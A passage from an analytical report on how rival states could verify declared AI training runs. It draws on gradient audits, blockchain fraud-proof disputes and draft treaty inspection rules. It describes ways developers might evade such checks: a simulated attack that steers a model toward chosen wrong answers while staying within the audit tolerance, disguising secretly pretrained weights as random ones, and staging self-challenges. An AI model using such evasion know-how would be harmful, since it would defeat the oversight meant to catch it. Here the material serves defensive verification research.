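The comparison uses gradients, the numbers used in training to adjust each weight. Before the job starts, the customer or a contractor repeats a short honest run on different chips and records how far the gradients differ. Su and colleagues did this on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They set the boundary at three times the largest differences they recorded, to leave a safety margin. The committee rejects an interval if its differences exceed this boundary at any percentile in a set range.

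Even before it was tripled, the boundary wrongly rejected at most 0.433 per cent of honest steps in any test. Su and colleagues also reused tripled boundaries on jobs with different data, text lengths or chips. The average rate of wrongful rejection was 0.055 per cent, but it reached 1.1 per cent when they applied a boundary from a mathematics dataset to general instructions.

These rates apply to one interval, and a single rejection fails the whole run. A run of a million steps with checkpoints every 2,000 has 500 intervals, and a 5 per cent audit checks 25 of them. If errors are independent, an honest run would fail about 1.4 per cent of the time at the average rate and about 24 per cent at the worst rate. A customer could easily repeat a doubtful audit, but a government would find it harder to retract a mistaken announcement that its rival had failed.

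Su and colleagues tested the tolerance by skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, computing at lower precision and altering the data, and the check rejected every interval they had tampered with. They also simulated a company that knows the boundary and pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers as far as the boundary allows. In Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, this changed 86 of 100 targeted answers without a check and none with it. Under an older method, which compares weights using a single distance, all the attacks on this model succeeded when the intervals were 2,000 steps long.

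Random selection is weaker against a company that cheats rarely. An audit of 25 intervals out of 500 has a 5 per cent chance of including a single false one, and about a 93 per cent chance of including at least one if 50 are false. Su and colleagues therefore combine audits with a deposit that the company forfeits if it fails one. In their example, the deposit needed to make cheating unprofitable is about $2,436 at a 1 per cent audit rate and about $493 at 5 per cent. At the 5 per cent audit rate, a five-member committee added 14.3 per cent to the total computation.

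The system assumes that most committee members are honest and that they may see the training data. Two rival states could count on neither.

### How far the tests are from frontier scale

Su and colleagues trained only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters when they measured overhead, although they also checked that honest differences stayed within the boundary when training about a billion. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) trained models of up to 2.02 billion parameters from scratch on up to two chips. Their system fingerprints every update and repeats a random 1 per cent of them while training continues. This added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use. A cheat who falsified 100 updates would have about a 37 per cent chance of escaping the random repeats, falling to less than 1 per cent for 500 updates.

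This low overhead requires a different kind of trust. The repeats run on the developer's own machines, and the fast version relies on a disguised program that the developer must be unable to copy or alter. That may be enough for the intended users, researchers who publish papers, but a government with a skilled intelligence service would be a much stronger opponent.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether statistics about a run could replace repeating parts of it. On models of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, no statistical detector tested could distinguish an invented run that copied genuine statistics from an honest one. Repeating random segments exposed such runs. The full method rejected up to 4.4 per cent of honest runs and took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model once.

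Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters on more than 16,000 chips in 2024. That is 200 times as many parameters as in the largest run Liu and Sharma tested, and about 8,000 times as many chips. Twenty full checkpoints of such a model, including the other numbers that training carries forward, would take up a manageable 100 terabytes or so at 32-bit precision. Nobody appears to have shown that two parties can reproduce a run across thousands of chips, or how far honestly computed gradients would differ at that size.

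### Deposits and deadlines in optimistic rollups

Ethereum, a public blockchain, is expensive to use because thousands of computers repeat each calculation. In an optimistic rollup, a proposer does the calculations elsewhere and posts the result to Ethereum, where it becomes final after about seven days unless somebody disputes it. The parties to a dispute narrow it to one step, as in Verde, and a program on Ethereum checks that step. A false result could let a thief withdraw other people's money.

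Anyone who posts a result on Arbitrum One, a major rollup, must deposit 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency. That was about $9.2 million at the price Arbitrum used in its explanation of the rules. A dispute requires further deposits of 555 and 79 ether as it narrows. Honest parties get their deposits back, and those who defend a false result lose theirs.

The deposits are this large because a dispute can delay everyone's withdrawals by up to another seven days. Arbitrum calculated that a week's delay to the $3.4 billion then on the system would cost its users about $3.27 million in lost interest. It also wanted attacks to cost more than defence. Under its assumptions, an attacker spends $6.46 for every dollar an honest defender spends. Raising that ratio to 1,000 would have required a deposit of a million ether.

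A challenger with no deposit already in place would need all three amounts, or about $10.8 million. The rules let people pool their money without having to trust one another. The right to challenge is formally open to everyone, but most individuals could not afford to use it alone.

A challenger also has to complete its moves on time. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) examines whether an attacker could pay to keep those moves off Ethereum. An honest party needs to make at most about 60 moves during a week of roughly 50,000 blocks, the batches in which Ethereum records transactions. In about 1,000 of those blocks, the software selects the transactions that pay the most. To keep a move out of one of them, the attacker would have to outbid the defender for almost all of the block's space.

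### Few years of open disputes

There appears to be no published count of genuine challenges, and neither Arbitrum nor Optimism, which develops the rollup OP Mainnet, appears to have reported a dispute that stopped a real theft. For much of their history, though, outsiders could not start a dispute.

| System | Who could dispute a result |
|---|---|
| OP Mainnet, before June 2024 | Nobody, since it had no working dispute system |
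| OP Mainnet, June to August 2024 | Anyone |
| OP Mainnet, from August 2024 until a software fix | Trusted parties only |
| Arbitrum One, before 12 February 2025 | Parties on an approved list |
| Arbitrum One, since 12 February 2025 | Anyone with the deposits |

Before June 2024, OP Mainnet had a seven-day waiting period but no procedure for proving a result false. Blockworks' *Optimism’s permissionless fault-proof system is now on OP Sepolia* reports that two groups of people holding special keys would have had to agree to change the system if they discovered fraud. The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* reports that most optimistic rollups still had nothing similar when OP Mainnet's open fault-proof system started. The absence of disputes in those years is therefore not evidence of deterrence, and neither is the absence of inspections under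 the test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force.

The open dispute system on OP Mainnet lasted about two months. In August 2024, after audits found several flaws, its operators went back to relying on trusted parties, according to The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024). A fix was due on 10 September. One of the audits, by Code4rena (2024), found 16 flaws, five of high severity, in 1,847 lines of code. ForkLog reported that nobody had exploited any of the flaws.

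More flaws came to light after the fix. Optimism's *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* describes how an attacker could have given a calculation an input too large for Ethereum to accept. The referee program would have been unable to check the disputed step, and the wrong party could have won. The attacker would have had to risk about 300 ether in deposits, and the operators could have cancelled the result by hand. According to Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system*, an audit in January 2026 also found flaws in a backup version of the program. The developers fixed them by February and disclosed them in March.

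Recomputing one step has a single right answer in theory, but people still have to write the program that does it. Optimism assumes that its programs contain errors and lets human operators overrule them. Two rival states would have to agree on who could overrule a referee for AI training, which would bring back some of the politics that automation was meant to remove.

The record since open challenges began suggests deterrence, though it covers less than two years on Arbitrum. All transactions are public, and every Arbitrum computer checks the posted results by default. An attacker should therefore expect somebody to notice a false result, and would then lose millions of dollars. The data also stay public, so anyone can recheck old results, and a successful theft would leave owners missing money. No such theft appears to have come to light on either system. This lack of known thefts is more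 informative than a lack of known violations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where Syria could keep bombs hidden for more than a decade.

Inattention is harder to rule out, because a checker that agrees with a result normally does nothing and so looks the same from outside as one that has stopped checking. Arbitrum acknowledges that the protocol pays nothing to those who only check, and names the verifier's dilemma as a known problem. It expects people with money on the system to defend it out of self-interest.

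### Cheats who challenge themselves

A dishonest proposer may be able to recover most of its deposit by disputing its own result. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) studies systems that give the winning challenger a share of the loser's deposit. If an honest party challenges a false result, the proposer can bring a second challenge from another account it controls and make sure that this one wins first. With a deposit of 100 and a reward of 90 per cent, the fraud fails but the proposer loses only 10, and the honest challenger gets nothing for its checking.

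The proposer could also auction the right to win first. Honest challengers would bid almost the whole reward, because they would otherwise get nothing, and the proposer would collect the bids. A larger reward does not help, since the bids rise with it. Lee suggests delaying the reward or having challengers commit to their answers before revealing them.

Arbitrum limits this trick by guaranteeing the winner only 1 per cent of the confiscated deposit, as Lee notes, though its members can vote to pay more. A proposer that wins a dispute against itself then still loses nearly all of its deposit, but an honest challenger is also guaranteed much less.

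Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, asked whether any set of rewards can both protect honest challengers from loss and make fraud costly. If only one challenger can win and the proposer or an outside party sells the first place in the queue, no reward is large enough to guarantee that honest challengers cover their costs. If the order is random, the reward has to rise with the number of challengers, because it must compensate each one for the likely case in which another wins. For example, if finding an error costs 1 and proving it costs 1, ten challengers would need a reward of at least 11, and a hundred would need at least 101.

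Designs that pay every successful challenger can meet both goals, because nobody gains from being first. But by the paper's formulas, they are not cheaper. A hundred challengers with the same costs would need a total reward of 200, so the proposer's deposit still has to grow with the number of people checking.

An accused government could ask an ally to dispute its declared run, argue the case badly and lose, and then present the matter as closed. Arbitrum's dispute system guards against such deliberate losses by attaching each claim to a version of the blockchain's history instead of to a person, so any honest party can take over defending the correct version. An agreement on training runs could copy this rule by letting any member continue a dispute that another started.

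### Testing whether anyone is checking

In *Looking for Attention*, Lee (2025) proposes random tests to catch checkers that have stopped working. When a proposer posts a result, a program on Ethereum occasionally picks one registered checker to test. The posted result is a fingerprint made by combining two others, which the checker must supply by a deadline or pay a penalty. A checker that has done the calculation already has the two fingerprints, and they cannot be worked out from the combined one. If the checker's answer does not match the posted result, either the checker or the proposer is wrong, and a dispute starts automatically.

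In Lee's model, a penalty of less than $1,000 and tests on fewer than 1 per cent of results are enough to keep checkers working and proposers honest. This result comes from a calculation rather than a trial with real checkers, and it assumes that all checkers have the same costs and attitude to risk. A dishonest proposer could also privately give the two fingerprints to a lazy checker, and the test would not show that the checker had done no work. Arbitrum describes rewards for passing such tests as a possible addition to later versions of its system.

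An inspectorate could ask a rival state at random for an intermediate fingerprint from a declared training run that it was supposed to have repeated. This would show whether the rival was checking, and a mismatch would start a dispute without the rival having to ask for one. The test would be less useful if the rival could choose its answer, because a government that had found a false declaration could conceal it by sending the fingerprint its opponent expected.

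### What rollup checkers have that rival states lack

A rollup publishes its transactions on Ethereum, so a checker has everything it needs to repeat the calculation. An ordinary Arbitrum checker needs no permission and little equipment. A state checking a rival's training run would have only the commitments to that run, without the secret data and initial weights, and would need a cluster of similar size to repeat it.

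The rewards also differ. On OP Mainnet, a successful challenger can claim the deposit posted with the false result. On Arbitrum the guaranteed reward is small, but many checkers have their own money on the system or earn their living from it. A state that exposed a false declaration would get no deposit to offset the cost of repeating the run.

A challenger in a rollup can also be an anonymous account. If it is wrong, it loses its deposit but faces no retaliation. If it is right, the program on Ethereum rejects the false result without a vote. A referee for training runs could establish that a declaration was false, but the model would already exist, and the other states would still have to decide how to respond.

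## Would rival states dispute a declared AI training run?

No agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to require rival states to declare their training runs to each other, so governments have had no declarations to dispute. But governments have doubted many claims about how their rivals trained AI models, and how they responded is the nearest evidence of how they would use a right to dispute a run.

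The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. They also agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A government could use the incident channel to ask about a run that worried it, but no published text obliges the other government to answer.

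*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that AI oversight in the EU, the United States and Britain has depended on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the usual measure of a run's size. An American executive order of 2023 required developers to report large runs to their own government, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary cooperation.

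### How governments and companies have contested training claims

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about $5.6 million, far less than American competitors were thought to spend. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100 chips, which the United States barred Nvidia from selling to China. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

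Much of this argument compared different quantities. DeepSeek had said that its figure covered only the final run, not earlier research and experiments, so it could have owned 50,000 chips and still have told the truth about V3. In November 2026 Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* estimated from the model's size and the amount of training data that the run needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips. This fits DeepSeek's account, but DeepSeek itself had supplied the figure for the data, so the estimate shows only that the account is consistent, not that it is true. A formal dispute could have tested whether V3 came from the declared run, but it could not have shown what DeepSeek spent on everything else, which many critics cared about more.

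In July 2026, the US government made a more specific accusation against Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". US rules bar selling these chips to Chinese companies. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice known as distillation, and of changing how it accessed Fable to avoid detection. He published no technical evidence.

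Such evidence came four months later from Unemployment Labs, which needed only the companies' published weights. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished model. The investigators searched for the hardware that would reproduce those traces. In six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, they found the pattern of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. The method also correctly identified the chips for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed them. This is strong evidence about the type of chip that generated the starting weights and good but weaker evidence about the type used for training. It doesn't show where the chips were or whether anybody broke the export rules, just as the uranium particles in Iran didn't show where the material had gone.

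Washington's main official response has been to restrict trade. In November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, and a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any diversion took place. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean officials had carried out an on-site inspection and questioned Megaspeed's chief executive in mid-2025. That is the closest any of these cases came to an inspection, and it took place in a friendly third country that cooperated.

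A government can impose export controls based on its own evidence, and the controls hurt the rival directly. A week before the blacklisting, the Commerce Department had also tightened sales of AI chips to outside companies' data centres abroad, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Experts cited in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said the tighter restrictions were reducing Chinese access to chips in the short term. A referee's ruling would neither restrict sales nor reduce access. As in the threshold formula, a government with a good alternative, such as export controls, must be surer of a violation before it prefers a formal dispute.

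Even blacklisting strains diplomatic relations, and the United States has sometimes refrained from it for that reason. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June 2026 a panel of government departments had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Disputing a Chinese declaration could cause the same friction.

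Most of the accusations have been American, and there appears to be no comparable official Chinese accusation about how an American company trained a particular model. This may be partly because Chinese companies publish weights and technical reports, while the leading American companies publish neither for their best models. A treaty would have to make both sides disclose enough for a rival to check, or the more secretive side would face fewer disputes.

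### What the proposals do with a right to challenge

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. Members would report every training run above 10²² operations before it began, along with all its code and data, and no run could exceed 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's R1 model used about 4 × 10²⁴, four times the limit.

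Under this draft, American and Chinese inspectors would be present at the training site, and both would have to approve a declared run in writing before it started. A doubtful government could block the run by withholding its inspector's signature, without accusing anybody, whereas under dispute-based verification the run would go ahead unless the government disputed the declaration. The drawback of requiring both signatures is that each power could also hold up the other's harmless projects to gain an advantage elsewhere.

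Suspected sites would need a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues model this on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its most important rule.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | The inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Council members vote to stop it | The inspection goes ahead only if every Council member agrees |
| Time to answer a request for clarification | 10 days | 5 days |
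| Access | Within 108 hours of the inspectors' landing | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision |
| People leaving the site | Inspectors may not search them | Officials may inspect them |
| Choice of inspectors | The OPCW sends them | Both the accuser and the accused must approve them |
| Limit per country | None | 20 a year |

The Executive Council would at first consist of only the United States and China, and the draft does not exclude a member under suspicion from the council's decisions. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. Each could request an inspection of the other but not force one, much as with special visits under START I.

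As a last resort, the draft would let a member with credible evidence of a prohibited project take "Protective Actions", even if its inspection request had failed. These include cyber attacks and military strikes on AI hardware, and the Council would review them only afterwards. Outside emergencies, members should try sanctions and similar measures first. Even so, a government could find it procedurally easier to bomb a rival's data centre than to inspect it. The coalition that struck Syria in 2018 chose missiles even though the voting rule for challenge inspections favoured the accuser.

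More technical proposals rely less on accusations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting. The operator of a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and a verifier repeats part of the listed work in a second data centre that both sides trust. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large hidden run. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted data centre "a tall order" and think most of the mechanisms they survey need years of research. In the meantime, inspectors could count chips and install cameras.

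Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Once fully developed, each layer could verify compliance on its own. A determined state could probably get round the technical layers today, whereas the other three need little preparation. But whistleblowers and spies usually provide a reason for suspicion, which a government or agency would still have to act on.

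Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list challenge inspections as one option for data centres, alongside periodic visits and inspectors who stay on site. They caution that inspections may need the permission of the suspected state, which could also hide chips or alter logs.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues go furthest in removing the need for a state to make an accusation. They argue that states do not invoke challenge rights against a violator backed by a great power, and they propose an automatic alarm that would use data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Their explanation fits Syria well. In a treaty between the United States and China, however, the suspected violator would itself be a great power, and an alarm cannot make it admit inspectors.

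### A run declared just under the limit

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations. State A declares a run of 9.5 × 10²⁴, and state B suspects it took 1.2 × 10²⁵. Assume they have already agreed on a referee, a sealed data centre that protects A's secrets, and software that gives identical results on different chips. Nobody has yet built these at the necessary scale.

On Nvidia H100 chips working at 35 per cent of their top speed, the declared run would occupy about 3,500 chips for 90 days. The suspected run would need about 4,500 chips for 90 days, or 3,500 chips for 114 days. Outsiders can hardly detect a difference that small. Unemployment Labs, for example, estimated that anywhere from 1,000 to 8,000 chips were used to train Kimi K3. B's satellites might show the data centre still giving off heat 24 days after the declared end, but A could reply that it was serving customers.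 B might also find the model too capable for its declared size, but that could equally mean A had better training methods. An informant inside the company would be more convincing, but B would be more reluctant to reveal one.

Suppose that B initially saw a 10 per cent chance that A would cheat, and that the heat is three times as likely if A did. B's confidence that A cheated then rises to 25 per cent. In the earlier example of a reliable inspection, B would dispute the run if the rules ensured that a failed accusation did the accuser little harm, because the threshold for acting is then 11 per cent. B would stay silent if failure brought embarrassment or retaliation, because the threshold is then 38 per cent.

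The table shows a dispute from B's side, counting from the day A finishes training. It uses the draft treaty's deadlines and the smallest slowdown that Arun and colleagues measured for reproducible training, 67 per cent, and assumes that no council can block the dispute.

| Step | What B needs | What B reveals | What B risks | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask A for clarification | A reason for doubt | That it is watching this run | Giving A time to prepare | Day 5 |
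| Open a dispute | Enough confidence to accept the cost of being wrong | Its evidence, if the treaty demands a reason | Disputes against its own runs | Day 6 |
| Repeat the run in the sealed centre | A's starting weights, data and code, and 3,500 chips | Little more | The cost of the repeat, and a refusal by A | Day 156 |
| Narrow the dispute to one operation | A's checkpoints | Little more | A mismatch that turns out to be a rounding error | Day 164 |
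| Respond | A penalty agreed in advance, or allies | How far it will go | Escalation, or looking weak | No deadline |

A would have had the finished model for more than five months before the referee ruled. Daley argues that if a regime detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model, it provides information but no warning. He therefore wants checks during training, a rapid challenge process and penalties agreed in advance.

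Each way of saving time has a drawback. The sealed centre could follow the run as it happened, but it would need about 5,900 chips to keep pace with this one run. The treaty could forbid A to use the model until the dispute period ended. Rollups impose a similar wait of about a week, but here it would have to last for months. The centre could repeat a random twentieth of the run in about a week. That would expose A if it had falsified much of its record, but would probably miss a single false interval.

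A full repeat might also find nothing wrong. A could train the model in secret for 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, present the result as its random starting weights, and report every later step accurately. The treaty could prevent this by requiring A to generate its starting weights from a random number that both states had drawn together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses joint coin flips of this kind for a different purpose.

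Near the limit, the two states might well agree about every operation but disagree about which ones count. State A might leave out abandoned runs, experiments, or the computing that another model used to write training data. Depending on the counting rule, the run could be 5 per cent below the limit or 20 per cent above it. Recomputing an operation cannot settle which rule applies. DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure, which excluded earlier research and experiments, caused the same kind of confusion. Daley recalls that opponents of a nuclear test ban used a real uncertainty, whether a large cavity could muffle an explosion, to argue that no ban would be verifiable. He expects similar arguments over computing limits.

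A could also refuse to hand over its data, citing military secrets. B would then know no more about the run and could only ask other states to treat the refusal as evidence of guilt. That inference can be wrong, as Iraq's case showed.

### Four triggers for a check

In the worked case, a state's request triggered the check. A treaty could also trigger checks by quota, random draw or automatic alarm.

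| Trigger | Best case | If the alarm is false | If the host refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's request | A tip about an undeclared site | The accuser loses credibility | The accuser must escalate or back down |
| A quota without reasons | Declared runs of a known rival | Little harm, since nobody made an accusation | The refusal is itself a clear violation |
| A random draw | Large numbers of recorded computations | Frequent, unless the auditor repeats failed checks | Missing records count as a failed check |
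| An automatic alarm | Unusual activity during training | Inspectors waste visits and lose trust in the alarm | A state or agency must take over |

Of these triggers, a state's request has the weakest record. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though states made several requests under the Stockholm Document's easier rules. Still, only a request lets a government act at once on what a defector or spy has told it about an unlisted building.

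Quotas have been used most, as in the American and Russian inspections under New START and its predecessors. Suppose A declares twelve large runs a year and B may recheck any three without giving a reason. A false declaration then has a one in four chance of being checked. That would have been enough to deter lying in the earlier inspection game, but not if a lie could win a lasting lead in AI. Quotas also cover only declared runs, and companies would have to open their work to foreign checkers repeatedly. And if a host refuses inspections, as Russia did under New START, a quota cannot restart them.

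If checks were chosen at random, governments would not have to decide whether to dispute a run. Cankaya and colleagues propose devices that fingerprint all data entering and leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and check it privately. The researchers calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that misreported one record in a thousand, however many records there were. The IAEA similarly carries out inspections on random dates.

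False alarms could spoil this result. Su and colleagues' audit wrongly rejected honest intervals at an average rate of 0.055 per cent. At that rate, 3,200 checks of an honest operator would produce about 1.8 false alarms, with an 83 per cent chance of at least one. An operator that misreported one record in a thousand would produce about five failures, which is not very different. The auditor would therefore have to repeat each failed check on other machines before anyone announced a violation. Cankaya and colleagues also exclude hidden computing sites from their scope.

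No treaty has tested a fully automatic alarm. The nuclear test ban comes closest, because its monitoring stations report tremors automatically, but an inspection still needs a state's request and a vote. The main advantage of an automatic alarm is that it could sound while there was still time to stop a training run.

Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power and network use, but in cooperative data centres where operators were not trying to deceive it. No published study gives a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone. Suppose an alarm correctly classified 95 per cent of both compliant and violating data centres, and one of 200 data centres was breaking the rules. It would go off for about 11 of them, and about ten of those alarms would be false. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce false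 alarms but miss more violations, so governments would argue over where to set it.

An alarm might be most useful to a government that already suspects something, because it could cite the public reading to support an inspection without revealing its own sources. But if the host refused the inspection, as Iran did over the Isfahan tunnels, somebody would still have to confront the host.

### What people disagree about

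Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect challenge rights to go unused when a violator has a powerful protector. The chemical treaty and Washington's delay in blacklisting DeepSeek support this view. But Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot by name, so governments are willing to accuse one another over AI. They seem more reluctant to use procedures that could embarrass them or upset a negotiation. A formal right to dispute would look more promising if officials used the incident channel between the United States and China to question particular training runs, and less promising if they kept to social media and blacklists.

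Others expect the right to challenge to deter cheating even if nobody uses it. Scher and colleagues rely partly on this deterrence, arguing that without a credible threat of detection, states may fear that their rivals would cheat. In the worked case, deterrence is limited because a rival cannot dispute a violation it does not notice. With outside estimates as wide as those for Kimi K3, B could easily miss a run 20 per cent over the limit, but would be more likely to notice one at ten times the limit. The right might therefore deter large violations but do little about small ones. Random rechecks of undisputed runs would show whether this was so.

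A more hopeful argument is that machine-checked disputes remove the obstacles that kept states from using older inspection rights, because no inspector enters a military site and allies cannot vote down a numerical finding. Tests so far support this for small models. In the worked case, though, the referee worked quickly, and most of the delay and risk came from repeating the run and asking A for its secrets. The most useful evidence would be a demonstration that two parties can reproduce a run across thousands of chips, which companies in friendly countries could attempt without waiting for a treaty. Ansari judges that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. He cites one estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to be present in enough chips.

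Disputes would matter much less if the main danger were runs that nobody declared. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and a cluster of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 35 per cent of top speed, it would take almost six years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. A hundred of these clusters working together would take three weeks if they lost no time exchanging data. The draft forbids this, but somebody would have to detect it. Scher and Thiergart expect progress in such distributed training, and they advise tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

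The Chinese models are some evidence that large runs are hard to locate. Unemployment Labs estimates that training each one took roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, and it could not establish where those chips were even with the finished weights. American officials had already suspected DeepSeek and Moonshot, so the chips had not gone entirely unnoticed. But these companies published their weights because they wanted other people to use their models, which a government training a model in secret for its own use would not do.
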